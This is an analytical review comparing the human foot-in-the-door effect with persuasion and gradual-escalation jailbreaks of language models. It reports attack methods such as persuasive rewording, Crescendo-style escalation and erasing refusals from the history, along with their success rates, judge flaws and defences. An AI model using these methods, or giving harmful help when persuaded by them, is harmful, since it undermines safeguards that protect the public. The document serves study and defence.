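# Foot-in-the-door and persuasion-based jailbreaks of language models

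## What is the foot-in-the-door effect, and how strong is it in people?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on code or on strings of characters that look random. Persuasion-based jailbreaks use ordinary sentences and borrow tactics that people use on each other, such as citing an expert or flattering the listener. One of the best known is the foot-in-the-door tactic, which means getting agreement to a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot to call him a jerk, and it declines. He starts over and asks for a milder insult, such as "silly". After the chatbot complies, he asks for "jerk" again.

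A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then use example answers and ratings to train it to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. This safety training makes refusal a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so the model can refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation history, including its own earlier answers, which is how a small request can affect a later one. Researchers usually score a jailbreak method by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer within its allowed number of attempts. A method allowed ten attempts per request will usually score higher than the same method allowed one.

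The people who design these attacks took their tactics from social psychology, often from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, who groups the ways of getting people to comply under a short list of principles. His book *Influence* has six, which Dolinski (2016) lists in *Techniques of Social Influence*. Cialdini later added a seventh, unity.

- Authority: people defer to those who seem to be experts or in charge.
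- Commitment: people who have taken a position or a first step tend to act in line with it.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to those they like.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: people value a thing more when it is rare or about to run out.
- Social proof: people look to what others do when deciding what to do themselves.
- Unity: people favour those they regard as their own, such as family or fellow members of a group.

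Foot-in-the-door falls under commitment in Cialdini's list, because agreeing to the small request is the first step. But Dolinski, a Polish psychologist who has run many experiments of this kind, points out that researchers disagree about why particular techniques work, so Cialdini's classification of them is often open to dispute.

### The experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser (1966) named the tactic in *Compliance without pressure*, which reports two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, they telephoned housewives picked at random from the directory. The large request was to let five or six men into the woman's home for two hours to count and classify her household products. Of the women who heard only this request, 22% agreed. The caller had phoned a second group three days earlier to ask a few questions about the soaps they used, and 52.8% of that group agreed to the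 visit.

The women may have agreed to the visit because a caller who had rung before was no longer quite a stranger, so the experiment included two more groups to test this. In one, the caller described his organisation and asked for nothing, and 27.8% later agreed to the visit. In the other, he asked for the soap interview but put off the questions once the woman had said yes, and 33.3% agreed to the visit. Neither figure differs significantly from the 22%. On these numbers, neither familiarity nor a promise alone explains much of the result, which depended on the women carrying out the small task.

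About a third of the women refused even the soap interview, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser kept them in the count, so the rate among the women who did answer the questions must have been close to 80%. The lower rate, for the whole group, is still the right one to compare with 22%, because random assignment made the whole groups comparable. Women who agree to a survey are probably more obliging to begin with.

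In the second experiment, the famous one, the large request was to put a big, badly lettered road-safety sign in the front yard, where it would hide much of the house. Two weeks earlier, a different person had visited most of the residents and made one of four small requests.

| Small request, two weeks earlier | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Display a three-inch safe-driving sign | 76.0% |
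| Sign a safe-driving petition | 47.8% |
| Display a three-inch "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

The fourth row is more surprising than the 76% that textbooks often cite. Those residents had been asked to sign a petition about scenery, by a different person and two weeks earlier, yet they agreed to the driving sign at nearly three times the rate of residents who had received no earlier request. Each group had only 19 to 25 residents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

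It is also unclear whether this experiment shows a foot-in-the-door effect. Macmillan Learning's psychology blog post *The safe-driving sign study* points out that the percentages include residents who refused the first request, and that the 1966 paper does not report how many did. If many refused, being approached, rather than agreeing to the first request, might have led residents to comply with the second. The soap experiment is cleaner evidence because all the women who let the men in after the soap request had first agreed to it.

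### Why a small yes might lead to a larger one

The usual explanation for the effect is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the years after the experiments. Bem proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an onlooker would. For example, a woman may conclude that she likes soap operas because she watches them every day, unless she sees an outside cause, such as a television that gets only one channel. In the same way, someone who agrees to a small favour without pressure or reward may conclude that she is, in Freedman and Fraser's words, "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". She is then more likely to agree to the larger request because it fits her new view of herself.

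Researchers can test this by paying people to agree to the small request, because money gives them an outside reason to do so. Dolinski describes a 1979 experiment in which Miron Zuckerman and two colleagues telephoned people to ask for a five-minute talk about pedestrian safety, and two days later had someone else ask for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had given the short talk unpaid, 64.3% agreed to the interview, compared with 33.3% of those who had been offered $1.50 and 45% of a group that received only the large request. Burger and Caldwell (2003) also examined self-image in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*. People who received a dollar for signing a petition on homelessness were less likely to see themselves as altruistic than people who signed unpaid, and two days later fewer of them agreed to help with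 a food drive.

That is good evidence that the reason for the first yes matters, but weaker evidence for the whole chain from act to self-image to second act. One experiment that Dolinski describes does not fit the theory well. Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-image and later compliance in the same people. The small favour raised both on average, but the people who came to think of themselves as more altruistic were not the ones who went on to say yes. Dolinski also objects that people grant and refuse dozens of other requests in two weeks of ordinary life, and it is hard to see why one small sign should outweigh them all. He suggests that people grant small favours automatically and draw an inference about themselves only when the larger request arrives and they remember having said yes.

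According to consistency theory, people dislike acting against what they have already done, some more than others, even if their self-image has not changed. Cialdini and two colleagues tested this in 1995 with a questionnaire that measures preference for consistency. The small request was to spend a minute answering questions about television programmes, and the large one was to complete a 50-item questionnaire. Among people with a strong preference for consistency, agreement rose from 50% to 66% when the small request came first. Among the rest it did not rise (71% without the small request, 68% with it). Each group had 50 to 69 people, so the 16-point rise is only suggestive. Curiously, the tactic just brought the consistent people up to about the others' level. Commitment is a closely related explanation, since people who have started on a course feel bound to continue it.

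Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that six processes can operate at once and that their balance decides the outcome. Self-perception, consistency and commitment make a second yes more likely. Reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, makes it less likely. Conformity and attribution can work either way, depending on what people believe others do and how they explain their first yes. This account is less tidy than a single theory, but it also covers the failures, including studies in which the small request lowered compliance. The effect can also depend on who makes the second request and when. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, had either the same person or a new one make the larger request, either at once or two days later, and found the effect in three of the four combinations.

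### The size of the effect

In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) pooled the many experiments that followed and found that, under the best conditions, getting the small request first had a correlation of r = .17 with agreeing to the large one. The correlation would be 0 if the small request made no difference and 1 if it completely determined who agreed. If the groups with and without the small request are the same size and half of all the people comply, an r of .17 means that about 58% agree with the small request and about 42% agree without it. Squaring r gives .03, so the small request accounts for about 3% of the variation in who complies.

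A charity might be very glad of those 16 or 17 points, but they are far smaller than the effects that made the tactic famous. The same arithmetic gives about .32 for the soap experiment and about .59 for the best condition of the sign experiment. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports that nobody has obtained an effect of the original size since. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the soap experiment directly. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine and failed in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Overall compliance had also dropped over the decade. That may be part of the reason, since few people today would let a team of strange men search their cupboards after a phone call, and a first request can't make much difference when nearly everyone rejects the second. The failure is therefore stronger evidence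 against the 1966 percentages than against the tactic in general.

Dillard and colleagues found two limits on the effect. It depended on whether an incentive came with the first request, which agrees with the payment experiments, and it appeared only when the request was prosocial, meaning that it served other people or a good cause. The second limit is less certain. Dillard and Hale (1992), in *Prosocialness and sequential request compliance techniques*, tested it directly and found that people responded to how prosocial a request was, but that this had no demonstrable influence on whether foot-in-the-door worked. The effect also appeared with a request to count household products, which did little for other people or a good cause.

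The most recent large synthesis is *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). It covers experiments in which people first did, recalled or imagined something good or bad and then had a chance to act again. It includes 37 results from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. All of them measured the second response in the same session as the first, which makes them the nearest human counterpart to two requests in one conversation. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations towards agreeing to the second request (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). This corresponds to an r of roughly .21, a little above the 1984 figure. The estimate may be too high because one of two statistical checks showed possible signs of missing unpublished studies, and the unpublished results that the researchers collected all came from other kinds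 of experiment.

In those other experiments, people who began with a good deed outside a foot-in-the-door procedure were no more likely than anyone else to do another. So one good act does not generally lead to the next. Something about a sequence of rising requests seems to matter, and self-perception theory does not explain what. The theory implies that the effect should grow when the first act takes more effort and when both acts concern the same subject. Ferguson and colleagues found neither pattern after adjusting for other differences between the studies, although their measure of effort was crude. Forty years earlier, Dillard and colleagues had also found no link with effort and called the theory seriously flawed.

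Jailbreaks, however, start from a mildly bad request and move to a worse one, and there is little evidence on whether this works in people. In a second analysis, Ferguson and colleagues compared people who had first done, recalled or imagined something bad with control groups. Across 132 results from 14,443 people, they found no reliable sign that one bad act led to another. If anything, people made up for it by doing more good afterwards, by 0.27 standard deviations. Dolinski argues that totalitarian regimes use foot-in-the-door on their subjects, starting with mild demands and increasing them. That may well be historically accurate, but the foot-in-the-door experiments in this synthesis cannot confirm it, because all of them asked people to help.

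## How have persuasion and gradual escalation been used to jailbreak models?

At the start of 2024, most research on jailbreaks concerned strings of symbols, ciphers and elaborate role-play. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried ordinary persuasion instead in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 techniques under 13 broad strategies. The list includes most of Cialdini's principles in some form, along with less ethical methods such as threats and false promises. Each technique has a definition and a harmless example. Logical appeal, for instance, means giving reasons, and the example is urging a smoker to quit by listing what cigarettes do to the lungs and heart.

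The researchers then trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using a chosen technique, always as a single message. Their list of techniques includes foot-in-the-door, but a single message can't get the model to agree to a smaller request first, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques depend on a longer conversation. Their results therefore concern persuasive wording and provide little evidence about gradually escalating requests.

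### Persuasion in a single message

Their first experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then one of the most widely used models, on three requests in each of 14 risk categories. They wrote 20 versions of each request for each of the 40 techniques, which made 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 served as the judge model, rating each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

GPT-3.5 refused the requests in their plain form, but in every category it complied with some that had been rewritten using persuasion techniques. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often. Those involving hate, harassment or violence succeeded less often, perhaps because developers had clearer guidelines on toxic language to use in training. Logical appeal and citing an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats had little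 effect.

The ranking of techniques also changed with the subject. Logical appeal worked well for legal advice that the model isn't supposed to give and less well for political campaigning, while the reverse was true of appeals to negative emotion. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. Giving reasons was also one of the techniques that worked best, and no one would want a model that ignores reasons.

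The second experiment tested 50 harmful requests on five models. In each trial, the system tried the 40 techniques in turn, each in a new conversation, and stopped at the first success. Within ten trials, it succeeded on 92% of the requests with Meta's Llama 2, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4.

Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2 were the exceptions. In a comparison limited to three trials, persuasion never succeeded on either model, and none of four rival attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback during training may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

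They also found that GPT-4 took fewer trials to jailbreak than the older and weaker GPT-3.5. They suggest that a more capable model understands persuasion better and so responds to it more. But the evidence is weak. After three trials, the attacks had succeeded on 88% of requests with GPT-4 and 86% with GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. After ten trials, they had succeeded on one more request with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4.

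### What 400 attempts do to a success rate

Ten trials of 40 techniques allow up to 400 attempts per request, enough for even a very weak attack to usually succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 400 attempts, a p of only 0.63% gives a success rate of 92%.

The three-trial results provide a check on whether the attempts were alike. The table shows the chance per attempt that would produce each reported rate.

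| Target model | Success after 3 trials (up to 120 attempts) | Implied chance per attempt | Success after 10 trials (up to 400 attempts) | Implied chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68% | 0.95% | 92% | 0.63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 1.63% | 94% | 0.70% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 1.75% | 92% | 0.63% |

The two implied per-attempt success rates for a model would match if every attempt had the same chance of success. They differ, most likely because many requests succeeded early and a few hardly ever did. So 0.63% doesn't estimate how well a typical prompt worked, and the scan of GPT-3.5 suggests much higher rates for the best techniques. But it does show that a 92% success rate after 400 attempts is a poor guide to the chance that any single attempt will succeed.

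Mistakes by the judge model add up in the same way. If it wrongly gave the top score to one harmless answer in 160, then 400 attempts per request would produce at least one false success on 92% of requests. The judge agreed well with human raters in earlier tests (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that level of agreement can't rule out errors this rare.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that repeating unchanged requests can succeed without persuasion. The apparent success rate was 100% when any answer without the usual refusal phrases counted as a success, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% when the researchers informally read them. A fair test of a persuasive attack with 400 attempts would therefore compare it with the plain request, made 400 times. Zeng and colleagues instead compared their persuasive attack with other attacks.

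Success rates per prompt avoid this problem, and *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports some for a Qwen3.5 model from Alibaba. The model complied with 59.3% of requests rewritten as logical appeals and 45.2% of those that cited evidence. It complied with 15.6% of requests translated into French and 16.9% of those translated into simplified Chinese, both close to the rate for the unaltered requests. The gap is large for a recent model and does not depend on hundreds of attempts. Some of it may arise because a persuasive rewrite can also make the request itself milder.

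### Defences against persuasive wording

Several defences are designed for attacks that contain gibberish, so they delete, swap or insert bits of text at random. Zeng and colleagues found that persuasion attacks on GPT-4 still had a success rate of 80% or more against these defences. Using a model to reword each message before it reached GPT-4 worked better, but only cut the success rate from 92% to 60%.

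They then tried defences designed against persuasion. Telling GPT-4 that it was not easily persuaded brought the rate down to 38%. Using a second model, trained to summarise each message as its core request, brought it down to 2%. GPT-4 refused nearly all the requests once the persuasive wording was gone, which is some evidence that the wording mattered. But the summaries also removed useful detail from ordinary messages, and GPT-4's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 8.97 to 6.65 out of 10.

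The instruction barely reduced helpfulness. It also cut the success rate of a gibberish-string attack on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may therefore be a kind of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the model more cautious about everything. In *PsychoSafe*, guidance on how to refuse helped less, lowering compliance with logical appeals from 59.3% to 46.2%.

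### Escalation over several messages

In a conversation, an attacker can get a model to agree to a small request before making a larger one. In February 2024, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented the first attack based on this foot-in-the-door technique in *Foot In The Door*. Their system breaks a refused request into smaller ones that lead up to it. Across 60 requests and eight models, it succeeded 83.9% of the time on average. The rates were 68.3% on Claude 2 and 83.3% on Claude Instant, where two rival attacks never succeeded. So resistance to persuasion in one message does not guarantee resistance to persuasion over several. But the tested version also set the requests in a story, which the paper lists as a separate jailbreak tactic, so its success can't be attributed to escalation alone.

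Crescendo, the best-known of the early escalation attacks, moves from a general question towards a harmful one by building on the model's own replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*.

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) added a way to handle refusals. A second model writes a graded series of 12 requests, from a harmless one to the harmful goal, and the target model answers them in turn. If the target refuses a step, the system either adds a request of intermediate difficulty or asks the target to revise its previous answer so that it more closely matches the request it was answering. In the chatbot insult example, the first method would mean asking for a word between "silly" and "jerk".

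The system also removes the refused request from the conversation history, so the target never reads its own refusal. Researchers can't erase a person's memory of refusing, and in the 1966 soap experiment nobody who refused the first request agreed to the second.

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average across seven models. On 80 requests from another set, HarmBench, it averaged 91%. Five of the models were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, Weng and colleagues give 88% and 84% in their table but 93% and 90% in their text, even in the published version. The lower pair is probably correct, because only those figures match the reported averages.

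Repetition explains much less of the attack's success than it might for single-message persuasion. Weng and colleagues mention three attempts per request in their preprint. If these were independent, each would need a success rate of about 61% to reach 94% overall. The attack needed about 16 queries per request, while the strongest multi-message rival used 15 on average and succeeded on only 59% of the JailbreakBench requests.

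### Which part of the attack does the work?

Weng and colleagues removed the repair steps to see how much they contributed. The attack's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 98% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 92% to 75% for Llama 3.1. The graded series still succeeded more often than not without repairs. Repairs made the attack much more successful, though part of that gain may come simply from giving the attacker more tries.

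Longer series also worked better, up to about 9 to 12 steps. These results don't isolate the effect of escalation, which would require comparing them with matched conversations of the same length that don't escalate.

Weng and colleagues also tested the attack with only part of each conversation. It worked better when they kept the last few steps than when they kept the first few and then jumped to the final request. In the preprint, they conclude that even spacing matters, because a jump from step 3 to step 12 was much less effective than a gradual rise. The published version omits that conclusion and emphasizes the later steps. The test can't separate the two explanations, because keeping the later steps both puts more harmful material in the conversation history and makes the last jump smaller.

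Either way, the attack still worked without its harmless opening requests. This weakens the comparison with people, because the technique tested in the human experiments relies entirely on making a small request first.

Weng and colleagues also scored how harmful the answers were at each step. The average rose from 2.32 out of 5 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth, which they interpret as a sign that the model's safety training weakens as the conversation goes on. But each request was for something worse than the one before, so a model that answered every request would show the same rise.

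Safety filters, separate models that check text for harmful content, made little difference. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. With Llama Guard 3, the strongest filter tested, the rate was still 78% to 84%. Weng and colleagues suspect that gradual escalation helps the text get past the filters. That could explain why a filter passes the early requests, but not why it passes the final answer, which must be harmful for the attack to count. If a filter passes most of the answers that the judge model labels harmful, either the filter is missing harmful text or the judge is labeling harmless answers as harmful.

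### Equal budgets and stricter judges

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates are not like-for-like and do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for escalation by running five attacks on the same 159 requests: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and the attack by Weng and colleagues.

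Each attack first ran with roughly the budget that its inventors had given it, up to 50 exchanges with the target. It then ran with at most 10 exchanges and no restarts. The researchers also counted successes in two ways, first with the judge used for that attack and then only where three different judges agreed. These are the results on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
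|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Weng and colleagues | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

The smaller budget more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate, so much of that attack's apparent strength came from extra searching. The attack by Weng and colleagues lost only 7.5 points from the smaller budget, but the change in judges cut its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%. The rate fell similarly on GPT-5, from 71.1% to 12.0%. Crescendo had looked weaker than most of the other attacks, but under the strictest conditions it was the best attack on three of the four target models.

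Requiring three judges to agree is strict, because one mistaken "no" cancels a success, so 17.6% may well be too low. But the same rule applied to the other four attacks, and there is also a more specific reason not to take the 94% average at face value. The judge adapted from Weng and colleagues and the one adapted from Chain of Attack usually give similar results, but on the attack by Weng and colleagues, the second judge found less than half as many successes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can fit that attack too closely and inflate its score. For example, a gradually escalating conversation might end in an answer that is unsafe in some way but doesn't fulfill the original request. The 94% average can't be corrected exactly, because it comes from different requests and mostly different models.

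Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks. The method of writing messages mattered most, and Crescendo's worked best. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the target's last reply, whereas the other three plan the series in advance. Responding to the target's replies may therefore matter more than carefully planning a gradual escalation.

Gradual escalation still worked on models from late 2025, but its success rate varied widely between models. An attack that combined Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's handling of failures beat both original methods on 19 of 21 models. As scored by a single judge, it succeeded on 86% of requests with Gemini 3 Flash, 39% with GPT-5 and 25% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

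Researchers have also begun to train attackers to choose persuasion tactics during a conversation. The attacker in *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averaged an 87.3% success rate against four small open models, about one percentage point higher than a trained attacker with no list of tactics to choose from.

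## Does asking for something small first make a model more likely to comply?

Attack success rates alone can't show whether a small first request helps, because they don't include a comparison with attempts that skip it. The 94% success rate that Weng and colleagues reported, for example, may include requests the models would have answered anyway and successes that came from repairs and repeated attempts.

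A controlled experiment can separate the effect of asking for something small first from other influences on compliance. Researchers write two conversations that end in the same request. One uses the tactic, and the other, the control, leaves it out but has similar length, tone and context. They run both many times, allow one attempt per conversation, and compare the compliance rates. This is easier with models than with people because a model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so the same model can be tested in both groups.

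### A small insult before a larger one

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini is more likely to insult a user who first asks for a milder insult. In 1,000 control conversations, the user asked the model to call him a jerk, and it complied 18.8% of the time. In another 1,000, the user first asked the model to call him a bozo. After it did, he asked it to call him a jerk, and it complied every time.

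The experiment covered all seven of Cialdini's principles and a second request, for instructions to make a regulated anaesthetic. With 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and version, that came to 28,000. Overall, compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive ones. These are the rates for the insult:

| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt |
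|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% |

All seven control prompts asked for the same insult, yet compliance ranged from 2.1% to 90.4%. The social proof control told the model that only 8% of other models had agreed to call the user names. That ought to discourage compliance, but the model complied nine times out of ten. Raising the 8% to 92% increased compliance by only five percentage points. Something else in the wording, perhaps the mention of a study, had a much larger effect than social proof. This is a good reason to compare each persuasive prompt only with its own control.

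The size of the effect also depended on the request. When the researchers tried three other insults and two other drugs, in 70,000 conversations, compliance rose by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 39. Commitment was the most reliable principle throughout, but the order of the others varied. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped only about half the time. In the remaining cases, the model was already so likely or so unlikely to comply that persuasion made little difference.

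### The 2026 experiment

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) published their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in the journal *PNAS* in May. They tested three newer models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three ran with reasoning switched on, which means they worked through the request in writing before they answered.

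Every conversation ended with a request for help making a regulated substance. The researchers took candidates from US government lists of controlled drugs and drug-making chemicals, sorted them by type, tried them all on the models, and then picked six: a steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a chemical used to make other drugs. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt give 252 combinations. The researchers ran each combination 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total.

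Because newer models often hedge, the judge model sorted answers into three levels instead of scoring them yes or no: no compliance, partial compliance (some of the method without key details such as quantities) and full compliance. Its scores correlated at about .73 with those of two human raters. According to Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), the human check covered 70 conversations. That level of agreement leaves room for many individual mistakes, but they would distort the comparison only if they were more common for one version of the prompts than for the other.

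Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

These rates count partial compliance, so they overstate how often the models gave complete instructions. Commitment, the foot-in-the-door condition, accounted for about a third of the total gain. Without it, the average rise would be about 12 percentage points instead of 16. Overall, the odds of compliance rose by a factor of about 1.9, and the compliance rate rose by less than half. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, slightly overstates this result when it says the odds more than doubled.

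### How far the result extends

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The direction of the effect therefore looks solid, but its size is much less certain.

The 126,000 conversations consist of 252 cases, each repeated 500 times. The commitment test had 9,000 conversations in each condition, enough to reduce the sampling error on the 36-point rise to little more than one point. That precision applies only to these prompts, because repeating them reveals very little about how models would respond to others. The 18 commitment comparisons tested only one way of carrying out the tactic, on three models and six substances.

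The researchers also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That makes sense for detecting an effect, because a tactic can't raise a rate that is already 100% and may do nothing to one at zero. But it means the 16-point rise is not an estimate for harmful requests in general. The rise could be far smaller for the requests that developers guard most closely.

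Compliance also depends on how the prompt is worded. The newer models sometimes detected the tactic, and one model's reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when this happens, so they had to make their prompts subtler. For scarcity, they hid the deadline in a list of dull details. The 16-point rise is therefore closer to what a careful persuader can gain than to the average effect of flattery or urgency. Results also vary a lot between models and substances. In one case that Knowledge at Wharton describes, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the request for a steroid came from "your sister" instead of a stranger, while the average rise for unity was 22 points.

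The table also shows that the models complied with the bare request, which was the control for commitment, 47% of the time. That is higher than the rate for the *persuasive* prompts for four of the seven principles (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity). Those prompts wrapped the request in a scene or a preamble, which seems to have made the models more likely to refuse, and the persuasion tactic made up only part of the difference. The matched controls are still the right ones for measuring what each principle adds, but a rise over a matched control doesn't mean that the persuasive prompt works better than simply asking.

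The bare control also weakens the commitment result, because the persuasive version differs from it in several ways at once. It adds an earlier exchange, that exchange concerns a related substance, and the model has already given a full answer. Freedman and Fraser faced a similar problem in 1966 and added groups to separate the effect of familiarity from that of agreement. In a similar control for the insult request, the user might first ask the model for the capital of France. In another, the user might mention the word "bozo" without asking the model to say it. Neither Wharton study included controls like these.

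The reciprocity prompts offer a partial substitute, although the researchers didn't design them for this purpose. In the published example, the user gives the model instructions for the same easier substance that the commitment conversation starts with, then makes the same final request. Compliance across all the reciprocity conversations was only 24% to 31%, so related material in the conversation probably doesn't explain the 83% by itself. It seems to matter that the model supplied the earlier answer, though the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

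### Comparing the effect with the one in people

The commitment result can be put on the same scale as the human one. For two groups of equal size with compliance rates p₁ and p₂ and an average rate of p̄, the correlation between receiving the tactic and complying is

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄))).

With p₁ = .83 and p₂ = .47, p̄ is .65 and r is .36/.954, or about .38. For people under the best conditions, r was .17. The same formula gives an r of about .83 for the insult in the 2025 study and about .16 for all seven principles together in 2026.

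These correlations don't show that models are twice as susceptible as people, because a correlation also depends on how much everything else varies. People differ in temperament, mood and how busy they are, which lowers r. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. The human figure also averages over many experiments with different wordings, whereas .38 comes from one wording and from substances chosen because the models gave mixed responses to requests about them. The people were mostly asked to do a favour, while the models were asked to break a rule. I expect a broader sample of requests to lower the .38, but nobody has measured by how much.

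### The same request with and without its history

Another way to test the tactic is to send the same final message once with the earlier messages and once without them. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) did this with seven models in *Automating Deception*, using 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive views. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Target model | Illegal, alone | Illegal, with history | Offensive, alone | Offensive, with history |
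|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the conversation history made a large difference to four of the five OpenAI models and almost none to the other two companies' models. Newness and capability don't explain this, since Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, resisted far better than GPT-5, released in August 2025. Part of Gemini's resistance came from a filter that sometimes blocked the request before the model wrote anything. The researchers counted these blocks as refusals.

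For offensive content, including the conversation history lowered the success rate by 7.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.6 points for GPT-5 mini. The drop for GPT-5 mini is too large to attribute to chance, so a longer lead-up can also make a model less likely to comply. While designing the conversations, Kumarappan and Mujoo also noticed that mentioning the sensitive topic more often along the way led to more refusals.

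The offensive-content figures are less trustworthy than the others. The judge's instructions were to count any answer containing quotation marks or a pair of asterisks, a common way of marking bold text, as a success, assuming it must be the article the user had asked for. Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge that this could inflate the rates, but say manual review found no material effect on the trends. The judge's ratings matched those of human raters 98% of the time, but the raters used the same rules, so the match can't show that the rules were good.

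It is also unclear how much of this effect is due to foot-in-the-door. The conversations about illegal activities move from general questions to a harmful one, but they also build up a respectable reason for asking. In the offensive set, the earlier messages mostly express confusion and hardly escalate. The experiment shows that conversation history can greatly affect whether some models comply, but testing whether the small requests are responsible would require a matched history that doesn't escalate, as with the attack by Weng and colleagues.

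### Would judging the last request alone help?

Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called "pretext stripping", in which a safety check looks at the final message without the earlier conversation and refuses if the message is harmful by itself. They don't test it, but their figures imply that if the check refused exactly what the model refuses without history, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini involving illegal activities would drop from 33.5% to at most 0.7%. For GPT-5, the rate could still be as high as 28.9%, because the check wouldn't stop requests that succeed without any history.

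The name also overstates the role of the earlier messages. In the illegal-activities set, the final message repeats the user's pretext for asking, so the pretext remains even when the earlier messages are removed. Zeng and colleagues tried a defence that summarised each message as its core request, which would remove the pretext but also make the model less helpful.

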